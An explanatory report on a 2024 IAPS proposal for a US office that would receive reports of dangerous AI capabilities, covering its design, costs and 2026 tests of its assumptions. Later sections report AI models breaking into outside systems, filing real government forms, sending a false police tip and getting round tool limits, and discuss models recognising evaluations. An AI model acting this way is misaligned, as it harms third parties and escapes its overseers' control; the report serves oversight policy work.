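# The IAPS Proposal for an Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security

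## What did IAPS propose in 2024, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The early warning system for AI-powered threats is a 2024 proposal for a US government office that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities in AI models and pass them to the agencies able to respond. Companies training the most powerful models would have to report certain test results to the office, and anyone else could report voluntarily. The system was meant to give agencies more time to act by telling them of a new capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, before the public heard of it and before an adversary could use it.

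The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the proposal in two documents. The first is a research report of June 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a policy memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, condenses that report. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, published the memo as part of its "AI Legislation Policy Sprint", a project to supply Congress with ideas for AI bills.

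The IAPS memo appeared by 28 June 2024, probably in that same week. FAS had put out an open call that spring and chosen fifteen memos, according to Robusto (2024), in *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint*, a statement from another participant. A companion memo by Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), *Message Incoming*, is dated 25 June. Dutta (2024), another contributor, wrote on 28 June in *Policy memo published for the FAS AI Legislation Policy Sprint* that the full set had been published. The sprint's landing page, *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024), is dated 4 March, but that is too early for the memos because the page refers to a Senate roadmap on AI that came out in May.

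The longer report contains seven recommendations, four for the US government and three for AI developers, but does not specify which agency should house the new office. In the shorter version, Kraprayoon and colleagues kept two of these recommendations and addressed them to Congress. They proposed that Congress fund the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, to receive and distribute the reports, and require developers to send them. They also proposed that Congress name agencies to lead the response to each type of threat.

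IAPS worried that new AI capabilities appear unpredictably, sometimes after a model's release, and that nobody had settled what should happen once a test found one. On its website, IAPS put the question as "who should know first, and how?" Neither version of the proposal depends on a claim that the models of 2024 were already dangerous. The memo said that tests of the most advanced models gave "no immediate concern" that they could meaningfully help a malicious actor threaten national security.

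That question set the proposal apart from incident reporting, which several groups were promoting at the time. Croxton and colleagues wanted a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches. Kraprayoon and colleagues supported incident reporting too, but they wanted officials to hear about a capability before it hurt anyone, and incident reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong. The two ideas overlap, though. The incident-reporting memo opens with the question of what a laboratory would do if it found that its model "had a novel dangerous capability".

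### How the authors arrived at the design

The IAPS team began with desk research, which produced a first list of gaps and some tentative remedies. They took these to 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia, including staff at AI companies and at outside organisations that test models. Seven of the experts attended a pilot workshop. The team then switched to individual interviews, which busy officials and company staff could fit in more easily. These were semi-structured, so the interviewer brought a set of topics but could also pursue points that came up in the answers. Some interviews dealt with a single recommendation and others with the system's overall design. The team revised the design as criticisms came in, and the final gaps and recommendations differed substantially from the initial ones.

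Interviews are a sensible way to find out why companies and researchers keep test results to themselves. The reasons are often private, such as a lawyer's caution or doubts about a department's computer security, and people in the field know them long before anyone writes them down. The revisions also count in the team's favour, since they suggest the interviewers were doing more than collecting endorsements.

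But the 66 interviewees were chosen for their expertise, so their answers can't be used to estimate how common a problem is, and the team usually attributes shared concerns to "several" interviewees without giving a number. Many interviewees also had a stake in what the team recommended. Company staff would have to work under any reporting requirement, and professional evaluators could gain work from one. Their accounts of the obstacles are better evidence than their opinions of the proposed system. The system had no trial run, and the longer report illustrates it with two hypothetical cases, one about hacking and one about biological design.

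### What counts as a dual-use capability

In export control, "dual-use" usually describes goods with both civilian and military applications. IAPS instead defines a dual-use capability by the harm it could cause, as something a model can do that poses a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. Such a capability may in some cases also help defend against these risks.

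The first half of that definition comes from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of October 2023. The official text, in the Federal Register (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing such a risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gives three examples:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
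- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model that has the capability meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to prevent users from accessing it.

Dual-use capabilities vary widely in how much good they can do. A model that finds unknown flaws in power grid software is as useful to an engineer who wants to fix them as to an attacker. Biological design tools may speed up work on vaccines. A defensive use is harder to see for a model's ability to evade human control, and the IAPS team accepted that some dual-use capabilities have no defensive use.

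The order's definition does not say how far a barrier must fall for the drop to be "substantial". IAPS noted in its list of questions for further research that little public work had gone into setting such thresholds, whether by specifying forbidden outputs, a degree of help to a malicious user, or a score on a particular test. There was also no agreement on severity. One reader might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more. The developer usually sees the evidence first, so a vague definition leaves the decision to report with a company that may have good commercial reasons to stay quiet.

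### The model from cybersecurity

The IAPS proposal is based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice by which security researchers report software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the details become public only after the maker has distributed a fix. Publishing the flaw first would inform attackers and defenders at the same time, while the defenders still had to write a fix. An intermediary can help when the finder does not know whom to tell or when a flaw affects many products at once. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has this role in the United States.

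The IAPS version keeps the same sequence but applies it to AI capabilities that could threaten national security. Whoever first identifies the capability (the finder) reports it to the office that sorts reports (the coordinator), which then alerts the defenders who can reduce the threat.

The IAPS team called the borrowing loose, and it fits worst at the final step. A software maker can patch a flaw, and once users install the patch, knowing about the flaw is of little use to an attacker. AI capabilities often can't be patched in this way. For example, much of the skill a model uses to find exploitable bugs also lets it write and review code, so a developer would struggle to remove one ability and keep the other. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict who uses it or take it offline, but if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that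 determine its outputs, the company can't regain that control. Even without a leak, other developers will eventually reach the same capability as training gets cheaper.

Much of the repair therefore has to happen outside the model, such as in power companies' networks or the screening software of firms that make DNA to order. The people responsible for those systems may never have heard of the model. A software company can often fix its own product in weeks, but strengthening defenses across a sector of the economy takes longer and requires sharing the secret with many more people.

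### Reporting as it stood in mid-2024

Part of such a system already existed when the memo came out. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make AI developers report to the government. According to the text in the Federal Register, companies developing dual-use foundation models, or intending to, had to give information on three matters:

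- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out a model's harmful behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to replicate itself.

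Until a more considered rule was set, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The IAPS team observed that such thresholds largely excluded models that existed in 2024, so the requirement was aimed mostly at future ones. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters as well.

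BIS received the reports. Companies and independent researchers could volunteer information beyond what the order required, but the government offered little guidance on how to do so.

The reporting rules had a weak legal basis, as IAPS pointed out in the memo. The next administration could drop them, as President Trump did when he revoked the order in January 2025, or a court could rule that the Defense Production Act did not authorize them. The relevant section of the Act had previously supported limited surveys of the defence industry, while the order used it for a complex reporting duty with no end date. IAPS therefore wanted Congress to put the duty into law.

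### The four gaps

The IAPS team sorted the weaknesses of this arrangement into gaps in evaluation, reporting, coordination and defence. A warning would have to pass through these four stages in order, and a failure at any of them could stop it.

Evaluations are the tests that reveal a model's capabilities. Several interviewees doubted that existing tests would catch the risks they feared. They also said that a test built for one company's model could not always be used on another's, so officials might be unable to compare two developers' results on the same hazard. There was also no public standard for which tests to run. The team recommended funding the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), so that the government would not depend entirely on what companies told it. Otherwise, the team did not address the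 problem and assumed that workable tests existed and would improve. That is a large assumption, because the warning office would rely on test results and could not warn of a capability the tests missed.

The reporting gap exists because some people who know about a threat have reasons not to tell the government. A researcher who gets a model to produce classified nuclear weapons information could risk criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act just for receiving or mishandling it, though it was unclear how those laws apply to the output of an AI model. A chemist faces a similar legal risk if the only way to confirm that a model has designed a working controlled substance is to make some. Companies feared that officials would leak their trade secrets or that a candid report would attract regulators' attention. Employees had no whistleblower protection for such disclosures,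 and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Kraprayoon and his co-authors expected these pressures to lead to either silence or premature publicity, such as an independent researcher posting details of a dangerous hacking capability online. They argued from incentives and plausible examples, and did not document a case in which a developer had withheld a serious finding. Outsiders would have difficulty detecting such a case, so the size of this gap is hard to judge from interviews or other evidence available in 2024.

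Coordination was a plainer failure. BIS received the mandatory reports but had neither the task nor the staff to act as a clearing house. If a developer had told BIS that its model could break into the control systems of water plants, the officials who most needed to know would have been at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in a different department, and BIS shared only limited information with the rest of government. The companies could not easily coordinate on their own because they worried about losing intellectual property to competitors and were unsure whether exchanging test results would break antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had begun to offer a place for such discussions, but it was unclear whether members would share results there, and other companies might not be included.

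The defence gap concerns who acts after a warning. For some threats, it was fairly clear who should. The Department of Health and Human Services already dealt with biological risks, and the cybersecurity agency with attacks on infrastructure, so each could extend its work to cover AI. Executive Order 14110 had also directed the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to work on countermeasures, though much of that work was unfinished in mid-2024. But no federal agency had an obvious duty to respond if a developer found that its model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money to keep running. The same was true of models that deceive their operators, even though the order listed the evasion of human control among its three examples of serious risk.

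## How would a report get from discovery to response?

Both documents illustrate the system with a hypothetical hacking case, though the details differ slightly. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a leading AI company is partway through training a model when its tests show a jump in ability. The model can find and exploit weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure without human help. The company has not released the model, so few people know about this ability.

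The company is the finder in this case. Finders could also be government testers, independent security researchers, or evaluators that developers hire, such as METR, a research organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The company reports to the coordinator, whose staff work out what kind of threat the report describes and how urgent it is. They then send it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would lead on cyber threats. The coordinator's staff do not try to fix anything themselves.

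CISA, one of the defenders, checks the company's test using the government testing capacity that IAPS wanted Congress to fund. It finds the result alarming enough to tell the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model and restricts its release. Agencies responsible for individual sectors then work with the developer, using the same model to search infrastructure for flaws so that the owners can patch them. In the memo, CISA signs a priority contract with the developer and infrastructure companies to repeat this search regularly.

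The story ends a year later, when an adversary builds a comparable model and launches an attack that has little effect. The one-year gap is illustrative, not a forecast. A shorter gap would leave more flaws unpatched.

The longer report also describes a case in which academic researchers test a biological design tool before its release. They get it to produce plausible designs for dangerous viruses by training it further and adding software around it. If reporting is mandatory, they tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator. If reporting is voluntary and the developer doesn't report the finding, the researchers can tell the coordinator through a whistleblowing channel. The agency leading on biological threats then tests the finding in a Defense Department laboratory. In the longer term, agencies and DNA synthesis companies develop new ways to screen orders, because existing methods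 check for similarity to known pathogens and the tool can design equally harmful proteins that don't resemble them.

Companies would still be allowed to report a threat without going through the coordinator, for example by warning a contact at the Department of Health and Human Services.

### Who must report, and what

In the Federation of American Scientists memo, Kraprayoon and colleagues applied the reporting duty to any model above 10^26 computing operations, the general threshold in Executive Order 14110. They expected it to cover only a few large companies that could afford to comply.

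IAPS wanted the law to let officials change the computing threshold. It might drop to 10^25 if better algorithms let developers train more capable models with less computing, or if new software built around released models led them to behave dangerously. It might rise to 10^27 if society adapted or if models at the old level turned out not to be dangerous enough. IAPS acknowledged that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do.

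The team also wanted a reporting deadline but did not propose a number. They cited two precedents from cybersecurity. A 2022 law requires infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of discovery, and guidelines give federal agencies one hour. A deadline for reporting AI capabilities would be harder to write, because evidence of a new capability may build up over weeks of testing and the law would have to define when the reporting period begins. The team also called for penalties for missing or inaccurate reports and some way to check that reports were complete.

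A report would contain:

- the name and address of the developer or outside evaluator, an identifier for the model, and a marking to show how sensitive the information is;
- all tests for dual-use capabilities during training and before release, with their results, the scale of the testing and who took part;
- current and planned safeguards, including the company's plan for responding to an incident;
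- the computing used for training, including the amount, the time it took, the type and number of chips, how they were connected, and where and by whom they were run.

Developers would leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and their techniques for training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), because a rival could steal this information to build a competing system. The coordinator or lead agency could also hold back some details that other defenders did not need, such as testers' names.

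These omissions make companies more willing to report, but they could make a finding harder to check. In the biological case, the researchers bring out the dangerous capability partly by fine-tuning the model. A laboratory trying to repeat their result would need to know how they did it, which is close to what reports are supposed to omit. The IAPS proposal leaves the level of detail to a later standard-setting process.

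### Protection for those who report

Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, so a company might fear that a competitor would obtain its report. The IAPS proposal relies on the Act's existing exemption for trade secrets and commercial information to protect these reports. It also calls for agencies to avoid collecting insights into how a developer achieved a capability and, above all, not to share them with other companies.

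The team's model for handling legal liability was the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects organisations that share information about cyber threats from antitrust claims and some kinds of regulatory action. That law has since needed temporary extensions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that a stopgap measure kept its liability protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend them through 2035. Companies would also have reason to hesitate to report AI capabilities if their protection might lapse.

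Whistleblowers would get legal protection against retaliation by an employer or a company that had hired them as contractors, and a reporting channel staffed by people who understand AI. CISA and the inspectors general of the intelligence agencies already ran hotlines, but AI experts did not normally staff them.

If Congress does not make reporting mandatory, the proposal would fall back on Information Sharing and Access Agreements, contracts the Department of Homeland Security already uses to exchange information with outside organisations. Under an agreement, a finder would promise accurate and complete information about a capability. The agencies would promise to keep it confidential, to use it only for agreed purposes where the law allowed, and to give notice of any breach. This could work for a company that wants to cooperate, but the government could not use it to compel a report from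 one that declines to sign.

### Who would respond

After the coordinator had sorted a report, it would go to a working group of agencies, companies and civil society organisations. Either Congress or the president could set up these groups. The team proposed one for each of six types of threat and suggested a lead agency for each in an appendix to the longer report.

| Threat area | Tentative lead | Some other members |
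|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security | Energy, State and Defense Departments |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, National Institutes of Health, Defense Department |
| Cyberattacks | CISA | Cybersecurity offices at the Energy and Treasury Departments |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department | State Department, BIS |
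| Deception, persuasion, manipulation and political strategy | CISA | Federal Election Commission, FBI, Federal Trade Commission |
| Model autonomy and loss of control | A special team in the coordinator's office | Treasury offices for cybersecurity and for terrorism and financial intelligence |

The Treasury offices are in the last row because the team's idea of model autonomy includes a model acquiring money for itself. Every group would also include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for AI expertise, and the White House science office, for some oversight. CISA would lead two of the six groups, though it was missing from the AI task force the White House was promoting in November 2026, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026).

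The arrangement copies the way the government protects critical infrastructure, where each sector has a federal agency with relevant expertise, such as the Energy Department for energy. Fixed groups also save time because the coordinator can send a report to all the members at once, and they already know whom to work with.

The two documents differ on who should handle threats that fit none of the six areas. The longer report puts the coordinator in charge until a better owner is found, while the memo gives this job to CAISI. Under the longer report's plan, the coordinator would need much stronger technical staff, since it would have to run a response as well as route reports.

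Very severe and urgent cases, such as threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people, would go to the president and the National Security Council, which can direct the whole federal government in an emergency. The proposal does not explain how officials should estimate deaths from a capability that nobody has used yet.

Several of the experts whom IAPS interviewed worried that a series of small improvements could add up to a serious danger without any one of them setting off an alarm. The working groups partly addressed this, because they could keep watching capabilities that did not merit the president's attention. Even so, IAPS described the initial system as a "fire alarm", better suited to sudden jumps in capability. It expected Congress and the president to pay for continuous monitoring later if the evidence of danger grew.

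### Sorting reports by urgency

The coordinator would need a consistent way to decide which reports to handle first. IAPS suggested that NIST, the standards agency, create one with AI developers and security researchers. The method would be based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a system from Carnegie Mellon University that CISA uses to rank software flaws by the action they require.

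CISA (2022) explained its version in a guide for government bodies and infrastructure operators. Each flaw ends up in one of four categories:

- Track: no action is needed yet, and the organisation installs the fix on its normal schedule.
- Track*: the schedule is the same, but the flaw may need closer monitoring.
- Attend: supervisors get involved, and the organisation fixes the flaw sooner than usual.
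- Act: senior leaders get involved as well, and the organisation fixes the flaw as soon as possible.

Analysts choose a category by asking whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether an attack could be automated, and whether it would give the attacker partial or total control of the software. They then combine the importance of the affected systems with the possible harm to the public into a single rating of low, medium or high.

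The IAPS team preferred this to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores each flaw by severity. Critics found those scores subjective and too focused on technical severity. An official might not learn from a score how widespread a flaw was, for example, or what to do about it. An AI version of the preferred system would use attributes such as public impact and ease of exploitation.

CISA's method would need substantial changes before it could rank AI capabilities. In its decision tree, a flaw can reach Act only if there is evidence that attackers are already exploiting it. Otherwise it can rise no higher than Attend, even if it threatens many lives. An early warning system is supposed to produce action before anyone misuses a capability, so its designers would have to replace the question about exploitation, which comes first in the tree. CISA also doesn't let its analysts answer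 "unknown". They must choose the most reasonable assumption from past events. According to the guide, this requires reliable historical evidence, and there is little of that for a new AI capability.

### Staff and cost

The proposed office would be small, with 15 staff and a budget of $8 million a year. Staff would cost $6 million, or $400,000 each. Technology would cost $1.5 million, outreach and meetings $300,000, and training $200,000. The proposal adapts these figures from CISA's 2025 budget request for managing software vulnerabilities.

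On this budget, the office would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. At 100 reports, each would cost $80,000 and each employee would handle about seven a year. At 1,000, each would cost $8,000 and each employee would handle about 67 a year, or more than one a week. The lower workload would let staff examine each report closely and discuss it with the developer, but the higher one would leave time for little more than sorting.

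The IAPS proposal bases its range on three sources of reports. In its estimate, most would come from the 5 to 10 companies with the most advanced models, each running several kinds of test about four times a year. The proposal does not show the calculation, but one report per company for each of the six threat areas every quarter would give 120 to 240 a year. Whistleblowers would add few, since they would come from the same small set of companies. Independent researchers and the public could add many more, generally less credible, and the upper end of the range probably depends on them.

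Vague rules could also increase the volume of reports, because companies afraid of being punished for silence might report everything. IAPS cited the US hotline for child sexual abuse material as having a similar problem. To speed up sorting, IAPS suggested standard forms and an electronic signature that would automatically give priority to trusted reporters' submissions.

The $8 million covers only the coordinator. In the hacking case, CISA, the developer and the infrastructure companies do most of the work, and the IAPS proposal does not estimate what verification and patching would cost them.

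### One office inside government

The IAPS proposal calls for a single intake point because people who discover a threat often don't know whom to tell. One office could also use the same form for everyone, and a company would need to build only one relationship. Precedents include the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects reports on suspicious transactions and distributes them. The response needs specialists in particular threats, so the proposal spreads it across agencies. Because keeping all the reports in one place would attract spies, the proposal lists extremely robust information security among the office's essential qualities, alongside technical expertise, good connections and impartiality.

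The main alternative to a government office was an industry-run body. Several industries have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), usually a private organisation through which companies exchange warnings about security threats. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators suggested that Congress consider one for AI. The IAPS team preferred a government office because capability reports bear on national security and need strong protection. They also worried that an ISAC covering all "AI risks" would receive too many reports to respond quickly to the few that mattered most.

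According to the memo, government agencies have expertise on subjects such as biological weapons that is hard to find elsewhere, although most of the expertise on the AI models themselves is in companies and civil society. If a government coordinator proved impossible, the proposal allows for an independent one, perhaps at Carnegie Mellon or MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. An independent coordinator might hire more easily and could start without a new law, but it might need an antitrust exemption to pass information between competing companies.

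An ISAC and a capability office could coexist. The IAPS proposal suggested that an ISAC might suit information about attackers' methods and weaknesses in AI systems, which it distinguished from reports on what a model can do. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Nextgov/FCW reported in *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) that government and industry were still discussing the AI-ISAC in February 2026, and that a senior CISA official knew of no completion date.

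### The choice of BIS

The longer report found no obvious place to put the coordinator. It made the case for four existing offices but allowed for a new one. The memo proposed BIS because it already received reports under Executive Order 14110. Its staff also knew about AI and computer hardware from running export controls, and had contacts at companies that supply computing power. BIS was in the same department as CAISI, whose experts could help.

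Each of the other three had something BIS lacked:

- CAISI had more expertise in AI safety and already coordinated a consortium of companies and civil society groups. It was part of NIST, which is not a regulator, so companies might be less nervous about reporting to it.
- CISA already ran a system for sharing cyber threat information with most of the relevant agencies and with private companies. Its parent department could also exempt advisory meetings from the usual rules on public access.
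- The Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies had access to classified facilities for testing AI and close links to the nuclear weapons agency. It was much smaller than the others, so taking on the new work would need careful planning.

The memo did not weigh these advantages against those of BIS. The point in favour of CAISI counts against BIS in particular, because BIS can penalise companies that break its export rules. A developer might therefore worry about giving it evidence that a model was dangerous, which was one of the fears the legal protections were meant to remove. The case for BIS also relied on reporting that had started only months earlier under the executive order, and BIS lost much of that advantage when the order was revoked.

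## What must be true for the warning to help?

Wherever the government puts the coordinator, a report helps only if defenders learn of a capability before adversaries can use it and can do something useful in that time. Few events had tested these assumptions when IAPS made its proposal in 2024. They were tested in April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking skills much like those in the IAPS example. Several incidents later that year tested other parts of the design.

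### Finding the capability in time

For hacking, Mythos supports the IAPS team's assumption that workable tests exist. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which introduces the company's programme for sharing the model with defenders, attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to its general coding skill. Anthropic still recognised the danger before any general release. Its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says outside testers agreed. Mythos Preview, the version announced in April, was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

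A model's hacking ability is unusually easy to test, because an attack on a simulated network either works or fails. A claim that a model has designed a dangerous biological virus is harder to check, since the surest way to confirm it would be to make the virus.

Tests can also mislead if the model recognises them, because a model that behaved more cautiously under test, or did badly on purpose, would look safer than it was. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each one was to be a test. The score was the chance that a model gave a higher estimate to a random test than to a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison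 group scored 0.92. The results showed that models could often tell the difference when asked, but not that they hide abilities when they notice a test.

In 2026 some models faced the reverse situation, in which they were told that a real setting was a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5, a later version, still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. One edited transcript is limited evidence, but in that case doubts about the simulation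 did not stop the model from showing its capabilities.

### How quickly finders notice and report

IAPS wanted a reporting deadline, and the two deadlines it used as precedents, 72 hours and one hour, both start at discovery. Events in 2026 suggest that discovery can take much longer than either deadline.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour that the company had not intended:

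- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages.

The company judged the real-world impact minimal and said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. In one case, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of the applications.

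In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, and the website marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

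Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the nine days to three, but it would not have shortened the first 72 days because it would not have started until Anthropic noticed the tip.

The same problem occurred in other cases. One of the four break-ins by Claude models happened in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The wider search found no new cases of similar or worse severity. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about it until a week afterwards because its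 monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

A capability report should be easier to produce quickly than a report on incidents like these, because it comes from a test that someone chose to run and wants the result of. But no team of people can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so a company may hold evidence of a new capability for some time before anyone sees it.

A company that sees the evidence may still prefer to stay quiet. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, pointed out that a developer could face civil or criminal penalties for passing on findings that export-control law covers, which makes silence safer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, expected the government's treatment of Mythos to discourage reports as well. Officials forced the model offline in June, so executives who found a dangerous biological capability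 in their next model might hesitate to report it. Neither essay names a company that has withheld such a finding. Anthropic publicised both Mythos and its own incidents, but public examples like these would not include a company that chose silence.

### What sets the defenders' lead time

According to the IAPS team, a warning can prevent serious harm only if one of two preconditions holds until countermeasures are ready. Either adversaries do not know that the capability exists, or they know but cannot get a model that has it. For threats from a model acting on its own, the team added a third precondition, that security measures are strong enough to keep the model under control.

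An adversary can learn of a capability through a leak, espionage or a researcher's post about a model already on sale. It can gain access through an untrustworthy employee, stolen or published weights, or a rival developer's equivalent model. The defenders' lead time therefore runs from the day they learn of the capability until an adversary both knows of it and can use it. Secrecy and restricted access also support each other, because thieves have more reason to steal a model once they know what it can do.

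Secrecy about Mythos ended almost at once. Anthropic announced the model and its hacking ability on 7 April 2026, the same day it launched Project Glasswing, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Officials may have heard about the model privately before then, but now adversaries could read the announcement too. The warning also took a different route from the one IAPS had planned, in which the government would warn companies. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe companies with early access warning that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, after which officials showed interest in tighter controls.

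Whether the warning helped then depended on who could use the model. Anthropic limited it to about 50 organisations, but before mid-May at least one group had gained access without permission through an Anthropic vendor, as Just Security noted.

| Date in 2026 | Days since announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| Before 14 May | Under 37 | An outside group has gained unauthorised access |
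| 22 May | 45 | Anthropic publishes its first results from Glasswing |
| 12 June | 66 | The government makes Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable 5, a version with safeguards; at about this time it also bars the release of OpenAI's latest model |
| 30 June | 84 | Anthropic restores access; officials lift the restrictions on OpenAI at about the same time |
| 11 July | 95 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test |

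Leicht and Phillips-Robins wrote that officials held back the OpenAI model because they feared similar cyber risks. If the officials were right about its abilities, a second company had caught up within about 66 days of the announcement and was free to release its model after about 84 days. That puts the lead at nine to twelve weeks, compared with a year in the IAPS example.

This is a rough estimate. The officials' fears do not prove that the two models were equally capable, although the break-in at Hugging Face shows that OpenAI's models could attack real systems by July. A commercial release also comes with safeguards, so adversaries do not get the full capability. But Anthropic said that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

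Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, set a firmer limit, because attackers can remove their safeguards. Just Security noted that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly through distillation (training a new model on an existing model's outputs). Restricting access to Mythos might slow this but would not stop it.

### What defenders did with the time

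Project Glasswing was a large trial of the IAPS plan to use a model to repair the weaknesses it could exploit. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

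Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 to be real, although only 1,094 were as severe as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 (14 per cent).

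Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. The usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publication had only recently begun, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many were overwhelmed. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale.

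In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His point about patching fits the open-source figures but not Mozilla's. Most of the outside evidence for Mythos concerns a skill other than finding vulnerabilities. The British institute tested complete attacks, and Just Security argued that Mythos stood out more for exploiting flaws without human help than for finding them.

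The lack of detail is harder to settle. Anthropic withheld details because it was following coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the totals. A government office handling secret capability reports would face the same complaint, and Congress would find it hard to judge whether the office was working.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a few weeks might have been enough for defenders such as Mozilla, which control important software and can patch it themselves. For others, even twelve weeks was short. A maintainer who received a report on 7 April and used the full 90 days would have finished on 6 July, after the restrictions on OpenAI's model had ended, and users would still have had to install the patch. Just Security pointed to schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford modern defences, or that run old systems for which no patches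 exist. In the hypothetical case in the Federation of American Scientists memo, CISA looks for vulnerabilities in such legacy systems.

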